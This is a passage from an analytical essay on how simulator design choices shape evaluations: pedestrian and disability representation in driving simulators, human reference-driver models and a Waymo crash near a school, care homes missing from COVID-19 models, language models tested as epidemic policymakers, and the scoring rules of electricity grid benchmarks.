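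The researchers also ran InterFuser on two special versions of HABIT. In one, every pedestrian stands idle. In the other, every pedestrian comes from the car's left and tries to cross to the right.

| Test | Planner | Collisions per km | Risk of serious injury | Braking with nobody crossing | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HABIT | InterFuser | 5.24 | 10.96% | 33% | 1.64 |
| Full HABIT | TransFuser | 7.43 | 12.94% | 12% | 1.87 |
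| Full HABIT | BEVDriver | 7.19 | 12.35% | – | – |
| Idle pedestrians | InterFuser | 0.16 | 8.40% | 63.9% | 1.84 |
| Pedestrians from the left | InterFuser | 8.35 | 12.19% | 9% | 2.19 |

Prediction error is the average distance between the path the planner forecast for a pedestrian and the path the pedestrian took. BEVDriver makes no such forecasts, so it has no score for prediction error or needless braking.

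The two special versions are the most informative part of the study. In the version with idle pedestrians, InterFuser hit almost nothing, but nearly two thirds of its braking was for people who were standing still, and in one run it waited 12 seconds for one of them. When pedestrians came from the left, it kept forecasting that they would walk from right to left, and it braked too late. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in its training data. A test in which most people cross from the right would have hidden the fault.

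The headline rate of 5.24 collisions per kilometre means one about every 190 metres, far more than any human driver has in a real town. But HABIT's pedestrians are replayed agents, which walk around walls and parked cars but do nothing to avoid moving ones. The people in the recordings were mostly going about everyday activities with no traffic in sight, so the pedestrians' limbs move realistically, but a trigger in the program makes them step out. That probably explains much of the difference from Wang and colleagues' result, since a COMMOTIONS pedestrian waits for a gap. Ramesh and colleagues tested no human driver on the same routes, so nobody knows how many of these collisions a good driver would have avoided. The results do show that a perfect score on the Leaderboard depended on which pedestrians were in the simulation.

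HABIT has value judgments of its own. One is in the column for serious injury, which Ramesh and colleagues added because a count of collisions treats a bump and a death alike. They use a formula that they credit to Yanagisawa and colleagues (2017):

P = 1 / (1 + e^(3.164 − 0.288v))

Here *P* is the probability of a serious injury and *v* is the speed of the impact in metres per second. The formula gives 4 per cent at a speed of zero, 15 per cent at 5 metres per second and 43 per cent at 10. A curve of this shape never reaches zero, so we should expect some error at very low speeds. That error matters here because the planners' scores are also low. If those scores are averages over collisions, the 4 per cent minimum makes up more than a third of InterFuser's 10.96 per cent and almost half of its 8.40 per cent in the idle version.

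Speed is also the formula's only input, so it assigns the same risk to a nine-year-old, a fit adult and an 85-year-old woman with brittle bones if they are hit at the same speed. Two planners could get identical scores even if one mostly hit young people and the other mostly hit old people. HABIT classifies its pedestrians by whether they cross, so adding age to the formula would help only if each pedestrian were also given an age.

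Ramesh and colleagues make a more debatable choice in the column for needless braking, where they count braking as a false positive whenever no pedestrian crosses. If a child runs to the kerb and stops there, a car that slows down for her gets a worse score than a car that drives past at full speed, though many driving instructors would mark them the other way round.

### Adding wheelchairs and canes

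In October 2019 Starship Technologies paused its delivery robots at the University of Pittsburgh, within days of launching them, after one waiting to cross blocked a dropped kerb, as the invented robot did. A doctoral student who uses a wheelchair reportedly could not get onto the pavement and had to wait among moving traffic. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues recount the case in *X-World* (2021) to explain why they extended CARLA, which then had no pedestrians with disabilities.

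They designed 28 models of wheelchairs and canes that a user can attach to any CARLA pedestrian, and adjusted how the pedestrians move so that a blind pedestrian, for instance, sweeps a cane from side to side. They then produced 72,000 simulated images and tested how well a standard vision program of the time could find and outline the people in them. On a scale from 0 to 100, a program trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs scored 30.2 for people without aids and 8.9 for wheelchair users. Training on simulated images as well raised these scores to 62.8 and 31.3. Scores for the canes themselves were below 1 even after training.

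More simulated wheelchairs did not solve the problem. In a version of the test with eight categories of object, the score for wheelchair users fell from 38 to 26 when their wheelchairs had designs that were not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues also annotated 383 real images, mostly from internet videos. After training on the simulated images alone, the program scored 5.1 for wheelchair users in these real images, worse than the 22.5 it scored without the simulated images. Adding simulated images to real ones in training raised the score slightly, from 28.2 to 30.3.

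In 2025, Iñiguez de Gordoa, Hormaetxea and colleagues built *DiverSim*, a separate simulator whose pedestrians may have a wheelchair, a white cane, crutches, a walking stick or no aid. They tested YOLOv5, a widely used detector from 2020, on 1,000 simulated images of a crossing in sunshine. It found 71 per cent of the pedestrians without an aid and between 69 and 74 per cent of those with a cane, a stick or crutches, but only 51 per cent of the wheelchair users. The detector learned from photographs, so part of the gap could come from how the simulated wheelchairs look. Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues think scarce training examples are a likely cause, along with wheelchair users' lower height and seated posture.

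Newer detectors may well do better. The more lasting limitation is that both studies measured only whether a program can detect disabled people. Detection is necessary for driving safely around them, but a robot can recognize a wheelchair and still wait on the ramp, so a simulation that tests only detection cannot show what the vehicle does next.

### The human driver used as a yardstick

Some driving evaluations run a scenario once with the system under test driving and once with a simulated human driver in its place, then compare the outcomes. Somebody has to decide how alert, quick and cautious this simulated driver, known as a reference model, is.

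Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has used a reference model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". NIEON estimates when a sober driver who is already looking at the danger would react to it. Waymo researchers applied it to fatal crashes over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026). They reconstructed the crashes in simulation and replaced the driver who had to respond to somebody else's dangerous move.

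| 16 simulated conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

A lead of two crashes out of 16 is small, although Scanlon and colleagues also found a lower risk of injury with Waymo's software than with NIEON in every case. The comparison does show that NIEON is a demanding standard in one respect, since it would have prevented ten of these 16 real fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues state that no human driver is as consistently attentive as NIEON.

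They also distinguish between avoiding a conflict in the first place and responding well once it has begun. Their study measured only the response.

In 2026, Waymo announced the Reference Driver (ReD), a successor to NIEON that it developed with Delft University of Technology. Schumann and colleagues describe the research behind it. The model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that people act to keep surprise low.

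1. The simulated driver judges the other car's distance and speed from the size of its image and how fast the image grows. She does not notice growth below a certain rate.
2. She imagines many paths that the other car might take. Paths that obey the rules of the road count as more likely, until the other car breaks a rule.
3. She checks her current plan against those paths. The worse it looks, the faster a measure of surprise builds up.
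4. When the surprise passes a threshold, she compares a limited number of new plans. She prefers plans that keep her speed and lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, prevent or soften a collision, and leave a safety margin.

NIEON gives a reaction time, whereas ReD also simulates the driver's choice between braking and swerving and keeps revising it. Schumann and colleagues adjusted ReD's settings by hand to match how people respond when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car veers into their lane. They then tried the same settings on a third situation, in which a car turns into the driver's path at a junction. All three situations involve two cars and no pedestrian.

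One result raises the question of what kind of human driver the model should imitate. In one version of the oncoming-car scenario, most of the volunteers in a driving simulator crashed. The model resembled them well, crashing in 82 per cent of its runs. When Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52 per cent. Waymo describes ReD as a "careful, competent human driver", a phrase close to the standard in the UN regulation on automated driving. But settings that match ordinary volunteers produce an ordinary driver, and we could not learn from testing more volunteers how much better a careful and competent driver has to be.

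### A child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the circumstances that March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The robotaxi had just let a passenger out in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went quickly between it and the large SUV in front, and crossed into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

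According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car braked as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. Waymo added that, based on its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, and said the difference demonstrated its "material safety benefit".

A little arithmetic shows what the 14 mph implies. It is an illustration with assumed values, which treats the girl as standing still in the car's path. Suppose that the robotaxi began to brake 0.2 seconds after she appeared, slowed by 7 metres per second every second, and hit her at exactly 6 mph. At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, it covered 1.5 metres before it braked. Slowing to 6 mph, or 2.7 metres per second, then took

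(7.6² − 2.7²) / (2 × 7) ≈ 3.6 metres

so she appeared about 5.1 metres ahead. A human who brakes equally hard and hits her at 14 mph, or 6.3 metres per second, brakes over only 1.3 metres. She must have spent the other 3.8 metres reacting, which takes 0.5 seconds at 7.6 metres per second.

The same formula gives the outcome for other delays and starting speeds.

| Driver | Delay before braking | Starting speed | Outcome |
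|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 0.2 s | 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| Robotaxi | 0.2 s | 15 mph | Stops 0.6 m short |
| Attentive human | 0.5 s | 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| Attentive human | 0.5 s | 15 mph | Hits her at 10 mph |
| Attentive human | 0.5 s | 12 mph | Stops 0.4 m short |
| Slower human | 1.0 s | 17 mph | Hits her at 17 mph |

Waymo has a good case on reaction time, since half a second is very quick. In an example from Schumann and colleagues, a simulated human takes 1.4 seconds to start slowing after the car ahead brakes. A driver with a delay of one second would have reached the girl before braking. The difference in impact speed also matters, because a car at 14 mph carries more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph.

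The rows with lower starting speeds bear on an objection from Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he writes that models such as NIEON start the comparison once the child is visible, so they leave out whether the driver should already have slowed down. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman argues that a child running out is an ordinary event at drop-off time and that a careful driver would have allowed for it. He also told Axios, in *Robot vs. human*, that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

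Waymo's modelled human driver faces "this same situation", which presumably includes the robotaxi's speed. If so, the driver cannot be more cautious than the robotaxi was, however attentive they are. In the illustration, the same driver with the same reflexes stops in time from 12 mph. The robotaxi would have stopped in time from 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier. The girl's movement could change these outcomes. She came from the car's left and was struck near its right headlight, so she had probably crossed most of its width, and a car arriving slightly later might have missed her.

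Koopman's objection is right about what the comparison could show, but it doesn't establish that a careful human would have avoided the crash. That depends on how fast careful people drive down that street at 8:30 on a school day, and neither he nor Waymo gives a figure. The speed of typical drivers may not help answer this. William Riggs, a researcher at the University of San Francisco, told KQED in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones and many humans do not. He added that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more.

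There are at least three human drivers to compare with a robotaxi: a typical one who may be speeding, an attentive one at the robotaxi's speed, and a careful one who slows down near a school. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries overall should use the typical driver, because that is the driver they would replace. A parent who asks whether this car drove properly past a school needs the comparison with the careful driver, which she can't get from Waymo's figure of 14 mph.

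ReD might eventually do so. Waymo says it can model how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts, and the model already includes a preference for safety margins. An evaluator could start the run outside the school, with the girl still in her parents' car, and let the simulated driver choose a speed. The published tests begin with a sudden threat from another car, so they don't show whether the driver would choose well. Under HABIT's rule, the evaluator would also have to count slowing down as needless braking on every morning when no child ran out.

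NHTSA also opened an inquiry on 28 January into whether the robotaxi "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It planned to examine how the cars are meant to behave in and around school zones and what this one did after the impact, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported. The NTSB's account in March was preliminary and gave no probable cause. It described the SUV as part of a queue at a stop sign, correcting NHTSA's description of it as double-parked, and this detail matters for what a driver could have expected. A Reuters report of 9 November, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), still mentions the NHTSA inquiry but gives no result.

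The main news in that report was another NHTSA inquiry, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that may drive past stopped school buses. Waymo had issued a software fix in late 2025, but most of the incidents happened after the company said every affected car had it. In Austin, Texas, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. It hit nobody, so a comparison of impact speeds would miss the incident. A simulation can show this harm only if it includes a school bus with flashing red lights, children who get off and cross, and a count of the cars that fail to wait.

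## Choosing which groups of people are represented: epidemic simulators

A simulated epidemic may involve a whole country, so its builders usually sort people into groups and treat everyone in a group alike, whereas the builder of a simulated street can decide how to represent each pedestrian. When a harm falls mostly on a few members of a group, the simulator averages it across the whole group, and the results don't show that those few were harmed more than the rest.

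### How the simulators work

A *compartment model* divides a population into stages of a disease and sets how fast people move from one stage to the next. The SEIR model has four stages: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, built one for an invented city of a million people, so that they could try out a language model as its mayor. Leaving aside random variation and the mayor's decisions, the program makes three calculations for each day:

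1. The number of new exposures is 0.2 × S × I / N, where *S* is the number of susceptible people, *I* the number of infectious people and *N* the population.
2. A quarter of the exposed people become infectious, because that stage lasts four days on average.
3. A tenth of the infectious people recover, because that stage lasts ten days on average.

Early in the epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so 1,000 infectious people infect about 200 others a day. Over ten days each of them infects two people, a figure epidemiologists call the basic reproduction number, or R₀. Once half the city has caught the disease, 1,000 infectious people infect only 100 others a day, and from then on the epidemic shrinks.

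The model treats everyone in this city as interchangeable, so it doesn't represent differences in age or household size. It also omits deaths, because it has no compartment for the dead.

Modellers add groups by splitting each compartment, for example into children, adults and care home residents. They then need a contact rate for every pair of groups, so two groups require four rates and ten groups require a hundred. They can also give each group its own fatality rate and add places such as care homes, where people mix mostly with one another and the disease may spread faster than outside.

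An *individual-based model* follows simulated people one at a time. The best-known example from the COVID-19 pandemic is CovidSim, which Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London adapted from an older model of pandemic influenza. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, explains how it builds a country:

1. It divides the map into squares one kilometre across and fills them with people to match census data.
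2. It gives each person a household and a school, university or workplace.
3. It uses commuting data to set how people travel from place to place.
4. It spreads the infection through these contacts at random, and makes some people more infectious than others.

Closing schools in CovidSim stops the contacts that children make at school, whereas a plain compartment model can only lower an overall contact rate. This detail does not guarantee that any particular group is included. CovidSim could simulate hundreds of millions of people, but in March 2020 it included no care home residents.

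### Two policies and two groups

An invented example shows how much one missing group can matter. A region has one million people, of whom 10,000 live in care homes. A disease kills 0.4 per cent of the people it infects outside the homes and 20 per cent of those it infects inside.

Under Policy A, 20 per cent of the whole population catch the disease. Policy B closes more offices and shops but does nothing about staff who work shifts in several care homes. Under Policy B, 15 per cent of people outside the homes and 60 per cent of residents catch it.

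| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Infections outside care homes | 198,000 | 148,500 |
| Infections in care homes | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| **All infections** | **200,000** | **154,500** |
| Deaths outside care homes | 792 | 594 |
| Deaths in care homes | 400 | 1,200 |
| **All deaths** | **1,192** | **1,794** |
| Deaths predicted from one average fatality rate | 1,192 | 921 |

The last row comes from a modeller who has seen an outbreak under policy A and calculated a single fatality rate of 0.596 per cent from it (1,192 deaths among 200,000 infections). Applying that rate to the 154,500 infections under policy B gives 921 deaths, so the modeller recommends B. In fact, about 600 more people die under B than under A.

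The average rate is correct for A but wrong for B because B changes who gets infected. If B had infected 15 per cent of people both inside and outside the homes, the same rate would have predicted the number of deaths exactly, at 894.

B also leads to 198 fewer deaths outside the homes but 800 more inside, and officials can't weigh these effects against each other unless the simulator reports deaths in the two groups separately.

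### Care homes in the first COVID-19 models

Ferguson's team published its most prominent CovidSim results, Report 9, in March 2020. According to Ferguson, the team added care homes to CovidSim in May because they were prominent in the first wave. It also added them that month to SirCovid, the compartment model it used for regular forecasts. Until then, CovidSim assigned every simulated person to a household, so a care home resident presumably appeared as an old person living in an ordinary house.

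According to Caring Times' *Government failed to follow WHO advice on minimising care home Covid outbreaks*, the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that preparedness models built before the pandemic had left out care homes because they focused on influenza. That focus does not fully justify the omission, because researchers had already studied influenza in institutions. Hall (2025), a University of Manchester mathematician who co-chaired the government's expert group on social care, told the same inquiry that he had co-written reviews on the subject in 2012 and 2014. The 2012 review found that a delay in spotting an outbreak can let the disease reach most people in the institution.

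A rough estimate of the harm from care home outbreaks was possible, even though data were scarce. Hall says that very few models of these outbreaks exist even now, and that those few lack real-world data to set or check their values. But *Outbreaks in care homes may lead to substantial disease burden* recounts that on 9 March 2020, a week before Report 9, Manchester researchers sent the government's modelling group an estimate of the hospital admissions and deaths to expect if the virus spread unchecked in care homes.

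*Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* describes a care home model from this period. The model simulates an ordinary SEIR epidemic in the general population. The virus enters each home once, at random, then spreads there with a separate reproduction number. Homes are assumed not to infect each other or anyone outside, which rules out a transmission route that may have been important. *S0218 Preliminary analysis of PHE Care Home Data*, a paper for government advisers that spring, suggested that staff might be the link between homes. About 20 per cent of homes had reported a case by then, and the paper projected that at least 90 per cent would eventually do so if the trend continued. The start of social distancing did not appear to have affected these outbreaks, a situation uncomfortably close to policy B.

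Between 23 March and 19 June 2020, England registered an estimated 30,500 more deaths of care home residents than in the same period of earlier years, according to *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks in English care homes*. That is roughly one extra death for every 15 of the about 460,000 registered residents of English care homes.

The same gap appears in the fatality rates. Ferguson's team predicted that 0.9 per cent of infected people in the UK would die. A later study that Ferguson cites found a rate in England's first wave of 0.9 per cent without care home deaths and 1.43 per cent with them. If both figures are based on about the same number of infections, care homes account for 37 per cent of the deaths. Ferguson considers his team's estimate accurate, and it was impressive for its date, but the other first-wave estimates he lists range from 1.07 to 1.57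 per cent.

A better simulator might not have saved these people. Government advisers had the Manchester estimate before the lockdown, and nobody knows whether ministers would have acted differently if Report 9 had included care homes. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* (2026) came out in October. Dementia Community's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry publishes report on the care sector (Module 6)* quotes the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, as saying that adult social care appeared to be "something of an afterthought", and software was at most a small part of the reason.

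A model that included the care homes would still have left out one of the worst things that happened in them, the harm done by restricting visits. *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026) reports that the Inquiry found this harm to be "immense". If a simulator counts only infections and deaths, a ban on visitors will look better whenever it lowers either number, however lonely the residents become. Hall lists quality of life among the four kinds of data an epidemic model needs, and says good data on it were very hard to find.

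### What a vaccination model left out

In spring 2021, health officials in British Columbia had to decide whether to give front-line workers the AstraZeneca vaccine at once or have them wait. The vaccine protected people against COVID-19 but in rare cases caused a dangerous clotting disorder. A team of modellers compared the expected deaths under the two options, and also compared the options for individuals. *Value judgments in a COVID-19 vaccination model* (Harvard, Winsberg and colleagues, 2021), co-written by one of the modellers, examines the choices behind this model.

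| | In the model | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Traits of people | Age, sex, front-line status | Race, income, postal code, occupation, household size |
| Outcomes | Infections, hospital stays, deaths, long COVID, the clotting disorder | Costs, other non-fatal side effects of the vaccine |

Officials therefore can't use the model to predict what would happen if they offered the vaccine first in the poorest districts, or first to large households. Individuals can't use it to see how their own district or household affects their risk either. A 35-year-old woman who works on a supermarket till and shares a flat with six people is probably more likely to catch the virus at home, and has more to lose by waiting, than a woman of the same age and job who lives alone, but the model gives both the same risk. Officials also can't use it to judge whether the programme is worth its cost, or to estimate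 how many people would miss work with a fever after the injection. The modellers acknowledged that the true risk varies within each age group with exposure, medical history, work and social position.

How the model represents what it includes also matters. European regulators put the risk of the clotting disorder at 1 in 153,000, with a 21 per cent chance of death, while Canadian advisers put it at 1 in 100,000, with a 40 per cent chance. These estimates imply about 1.4 and 4 deaths per million people vaccinated, respectively. The team ran the model with both, which is good practice. Someone who fears the disorder more than most might still want to see results for a rate of 1 in 50,000, and Harvard and colleagues point out that no scientific rule determines where to stop.

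The modellers may have had no good local figures on infection by race, just as the robot engineers may have had no recordings of wheelchair users. Harvard and colleagues reply that leaving race out was still a choice, and they argue that the public should have a say in such choices. Missing data also do not remove the judgment because leaving out a factor is itself a guess about its effect. For a reader who uses the model to decide about her own injection, leaving out household size has the same effect as estimating that it makes no difference, which is probably a bad guess. Hall makes a similar point about modelling in general, saying that with a model you are guessing, but "without a model you are hoping".

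### Language models as epidemic policymakers

Several research teams have recently tested language models as policymakers in simulated epidemics. A model's score in these studies depends on which people and outcomes the simulator includes.

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since overtaken, as the mayor of a simulated city. Each week for a year, it received the latest case numbers and some from memory, forecast the next week's cases, and chose how far to shut down the city, from 0 to 100 per cent. In one version of the city, people ignored the disease unless the mayor imposed restrictions. In the other, they grew more careful as cases rose. They tested a single mayor and an average of ten mayors, each with and without a paragraph explaining how infections lead to more infections, and ran every combination ten times.

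With the paragraph, a single mayor had about a third fewer cases in both cities. Ten mayors with the paragraph reduced cases by half in the first city and by a third in the second. Without it, ten mayors did worse than one, because a single bad decision, such as lifting every restriction, could lower the average.

The instructions told the mayor to balance health against the economy and to keep the city open by default, but none of the three scores penalizes closing it. A full shutdown reduces transmission by 80 per cent, so each infectious person would infect 0.4 others instead of two. A mayor who closed everything from the first decision to the end of the year would have very few cases, very little transmission and easy forecasts, and would therefore probably beat every mayor in the study. One of the proxies in Pan and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment similarly left out political cost. Aoki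 and Ghaffarzadegan acknowledge that their city lacks age groups, limits on hospital capacity and economic effects.

A second study, *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), gave each US state its own language model and simulated April to December 2020 using real travel data. In the main design, the models could move trips to earlier or later weeks, but could not reduce the total number of travellers from one state to another over a six-week period. Across five states, simulated infections were 25.7 per cent lower than in reality and deaths were 34 per cent lower. Errors in the simulator could explain part of the gap, because the study compared simulated epidemics with real history.

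Reporting each state separately revealed differences that a national total would have hidden. In another design, each state halved arrivals from one risky state, and the travellers went elsewhere. Infections fell by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas but rose by more than 10 per cent in Arizona and Virginia. Shi and colleagues also calculate an "equity coefficient", which measures how evenly the improvement is spread across states. A policy could score perfectly on it even if the only people who benefited in each state were those who can work from home. The simulator also doesn't measure how delaying a trip harms the traveller, who may have wanted to see a dying parent in the first week rather than the fourth.

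Memon, Su and colleagues' *EpiWorld* (2026) is the most elaborate of the three. Its language model proposes measures such as masks, testing or closures, and tests them in a second model, trained on past data to predict how epidemics respond. Public health rules limit which measures it should propose. On US data from the Omicron wave, its policies cut hospital admissions over eight weeks by 59.3 per cent compared with what states had done, against 37.5 per cent for the best rival method. Memon and colleagues worried that the policies might exploit quirks of the learned model, so they took the policies produced for a different, simulated COVID-19 epidemic and ran them in an independent simulator. The reduction there was 25.5 per cent, slightly more than the 22 per cent in the learned model.

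That check makes the result more believable, but it used the same outcome, hospital admissions. A care home resident who dies without going to hospital adds nothing to that count in either simulator. The language model can look up an index of each area's social vulnerability, but the score doesn't depend on what happens to vulnerable people there. Memon and colleagues write that real use would require equity audits.

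| Study | Groups with separate results | Outcomes in the policy score | Not in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan | None | Cases, forecast error, reduction in transmission | Deaths, hospital stays, lost income, age groups |
| Shi and colleagues | States | Infections, deaths, active cases, evenness across states | Age, income and race; care homes; the cost of delayed trips |
| Memon and colleagues | None within a state | Hospital admissions | Deaths, deaths outside hospital, the burden of restrictions, vulnerable groups |

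Using language models as the simulated people too may not fill such gaps. Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues (2026) tried this with four models in *The Epi-LLM Framework*. They based the simulated people on survey answers from participants in an epidemic game at a university in Baghdad, and asked each one every day whether to go into quarantine. As among the human players, those who thought the disease more serious quarantined more. But telling the simulated people that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom did not produce culturally different behaviour unless the researchers also specified attitudes explicitly. An evaluator who writes "aged 85, lives in a care home" into a prompt may likewise find that the simulated person behaves no differently.

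### When one group is enough

Simple models have advantages, and Ferguson, who is responsible for one of the most complicated models, argues for them well. EpiEstim, a program from the same centre, estimates how fast a disease is spreading from the number of new cases each day and the usual delay between one person's symptoms and those of the people they infect. Ferguson calls it a useful first model early in an epidemic, before detailed information exists. CovidSim needs so much computing that the team could not keep refitting it to new data, which is partly why they built SirCovid. Small models are also easier to understand. The Imperial team checked its complicated models by switching off features until they should behave like a plain SEIR model.

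A model that treated the population as one group was enough to answer the biggest question of March 2020, which was whether to let the virus spread. Ferguson notes that any of the models in use would have predicted that an uncontrolled epidemic would infect at least 80 per cent of the population. At a fatality rate of about 0.9 per cent, roughly 500,000 people in the UK would have died. At 0.1 per cent, the toll would have been 50,000, and a milder policy might have made sense. Care homes could have raised the rate to 1.4 per cent, but that would only have strengthened the case for acting.

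A narrow model can also be adequate if its builders state whom it leaves out. *Efficient Bayesian inference of fully stochastic epidemiological models with applications to COVID-19* describes a model of England and Wales that excludes care home residents by definition and removes their deaths from the data. The paper explains that residents mix mainly inside their own institutions. Readers can therefore see that the model is unsuitable for care home planning.

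A single group is not enough when the policies being compared infect different people, as A and B do. This is especially concerning when the system under test is an AI that searches many policies for the one with the fewest infections, because that objective doesn't penalize moving infections into care homes. A later uncertainty analysis varied CovidSim's existing settings, but this can't show how including a missing group would have changed the results.

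An evaluator with poor data can still add the group and look for the point at which the ranking reverses. Harvard and colleagues suggest this technique, called threshold analysis, for the vaccine's clotting risk. In the invented example, policy B causes more deaths than A if it infects more than 30 per cent of care home residents. If it infects the assumed 60 per cent, it causes more deaths whenever the fatality rate in the homes is above 5 per cent. The evaluator would therefore reject B even if she didn't know whether the true rate was 10 per cent or 30.

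## Choosing which outcomes are recorded: electricity grid simulators

An epidemic model without care homes still counts deaths, so an evaluator can add the missing group and run the count again. In evaluations that use electricity grid simulators, the gap is in which outcomes are scored. The simulators represent the equipment in detail, but evaluators mostly score energy, money and time, and record little about what happened to the people who use the electricity.

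### What a grid simulator computes

A grid connects generators to *loads*, the points where customers draw power. For each moment, the simulator takes the output of every generator and the demand at every load, and calculates how much power flows along each line. Operators can't choose which line power takes, because it spreads over all available routes. A line that stays above its thermal limit disconnects. Its power then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn, so a single fault can grow into a blackout.

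Grid2Op is an open-source simulator from RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid. It repeats the calculation for every five minutes of simulated time. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways an AI controller in Grid2Op can relieve an overloaded line. It can switch equipment so that power takes another route, which costs almost nothing. It can also *redispatch*, which means telling some power plants to produce more and others less, and paying their owners for the change.

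RTE and its partners built a series of competitions, called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), on Grid2Op. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the best documented one, from 2020. Each controller had to run a grid through 24 separate weeks, two from each month. In one of the two tracks, an opponent program kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines. A run ended as soon as any demand at a substation went unmet.

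### What the competition score records

The first competition, in 2019, scored controllers on the spare capacity they left on the lines, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). A year later the organisers switched to cost. The rules in CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020) define three costs, where *p* is the market price of electricity:

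- Energy losses cost *p* per unit. Lines turn some of the power they carry into heat, and the operator has to buy replacement power.
- Redispatched energy costs 2*p* per unit, because the operator pays both the plant that produces more and the plant that produces less.
- After a blackout, every unit of demand until the end of the week costs *p* × β, where β is a number greater than 1.

The total for a week is the sum of the first two costs. If there is a blackout, only the third cost is added from then on. The organisers convert the total to a score.

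| Score | What the controller did |
|---|---|
| −100 | Caused a blackout at the first step |
| 0 | Cost as much as a controller that does nothing |
| 80 | Finished the week |
| 100 | Finished the week and also cut energy losses by 20 per cent |

A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. It trained its controller only to survive as long as possible, which made sense because survival was worth 80 of the 100 points. No team earned the points for reducing losses.

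Those points may have been harder to win than the rules suggest. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_2020_scores* is meant to calculate losses as generation minus demand, but it loads the demand figures for both, so the losses always come out as zero. With that code, a controller that beat the reference cost by 20 per cent would typically get 84 points instead of 100. An evaluator who reads only the rules would not find this error. The competition's server may have run a different version of the code.

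The formula has no term for the weather. The published code counts a lost unit of electricity the same in January as in May, although losing power is more dangerous in January if the heating stops. In nine of the weeks on the track with the opponent, every controller failed. Almost all of those weeks were in winter, when demand is highest.

The scores also omit emissions. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, designed a later competition around a grid that gets less than 3 per cent of its electricity from fossil fuels, but its score still consists of losses, operating costs and blackouts. If a controller replaces wind power with gas, the score includes the payment for the change but not the carbon dioxide emitted.

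The score also can't show who lost power. Once any load goes unserved, the code charges for all the demand on the grid until the end of the week, so it records a blackout in one village the same way as a blackout across a whole region. CodaLab's rules state that real grids restart after a blackout, but leave this out for simplicity.

### Newer benchmarks

RL2Grid, a benchmark that Marchesini and colleagues designed with grid operators, tests whether controllers can keep a simulated power grid running for a month. On a grid with 14 substations, the best controller lasted 99 per cent of the month on average. On grids with 36 or 118 substations, none of the reported averages exceeded 29 per cent. The benchmark's optional safety constraint on unmet demand records only whether generation fell short at each step, so a shortfall of 1 MW counts as much as one of 1,000 MW.

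Controllers have improved since then. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), the best ones completed three simulated weeks in 59 of 100 runs, compared with 37 for the controller they had learned from. According to the paper, a controller can earn a high total reward even if lines are sometimes overloaded.

The 2020 score is also still in use. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) use a language model to write reward functions, then train a grid controller on each and keep the reward whose controller gets the best L2RPN score. Their method did far better than the other methods tested, most of which failed to complete a single scenario. But a search like this would not favor a reward that protects hospitals, because protecting them would not raise the score.

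Other benchmarks test language models as assistants to grid engineers. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could identify the double failures that would hurt a grid most. The grid had 46 lines and transformers that could fail, making 1,035 possible pairs. Each model could check 80 pairs in a simulator before naming the 20 worst. On average, GPT-5.5 found 30 per cent of the true worst 20, while three smaller models found between 1 and 8 per cent. A simple rule that checked the pairs already carrying the most power found 52 per cent. Stronger language models have come out since, so the ranking may have changed.

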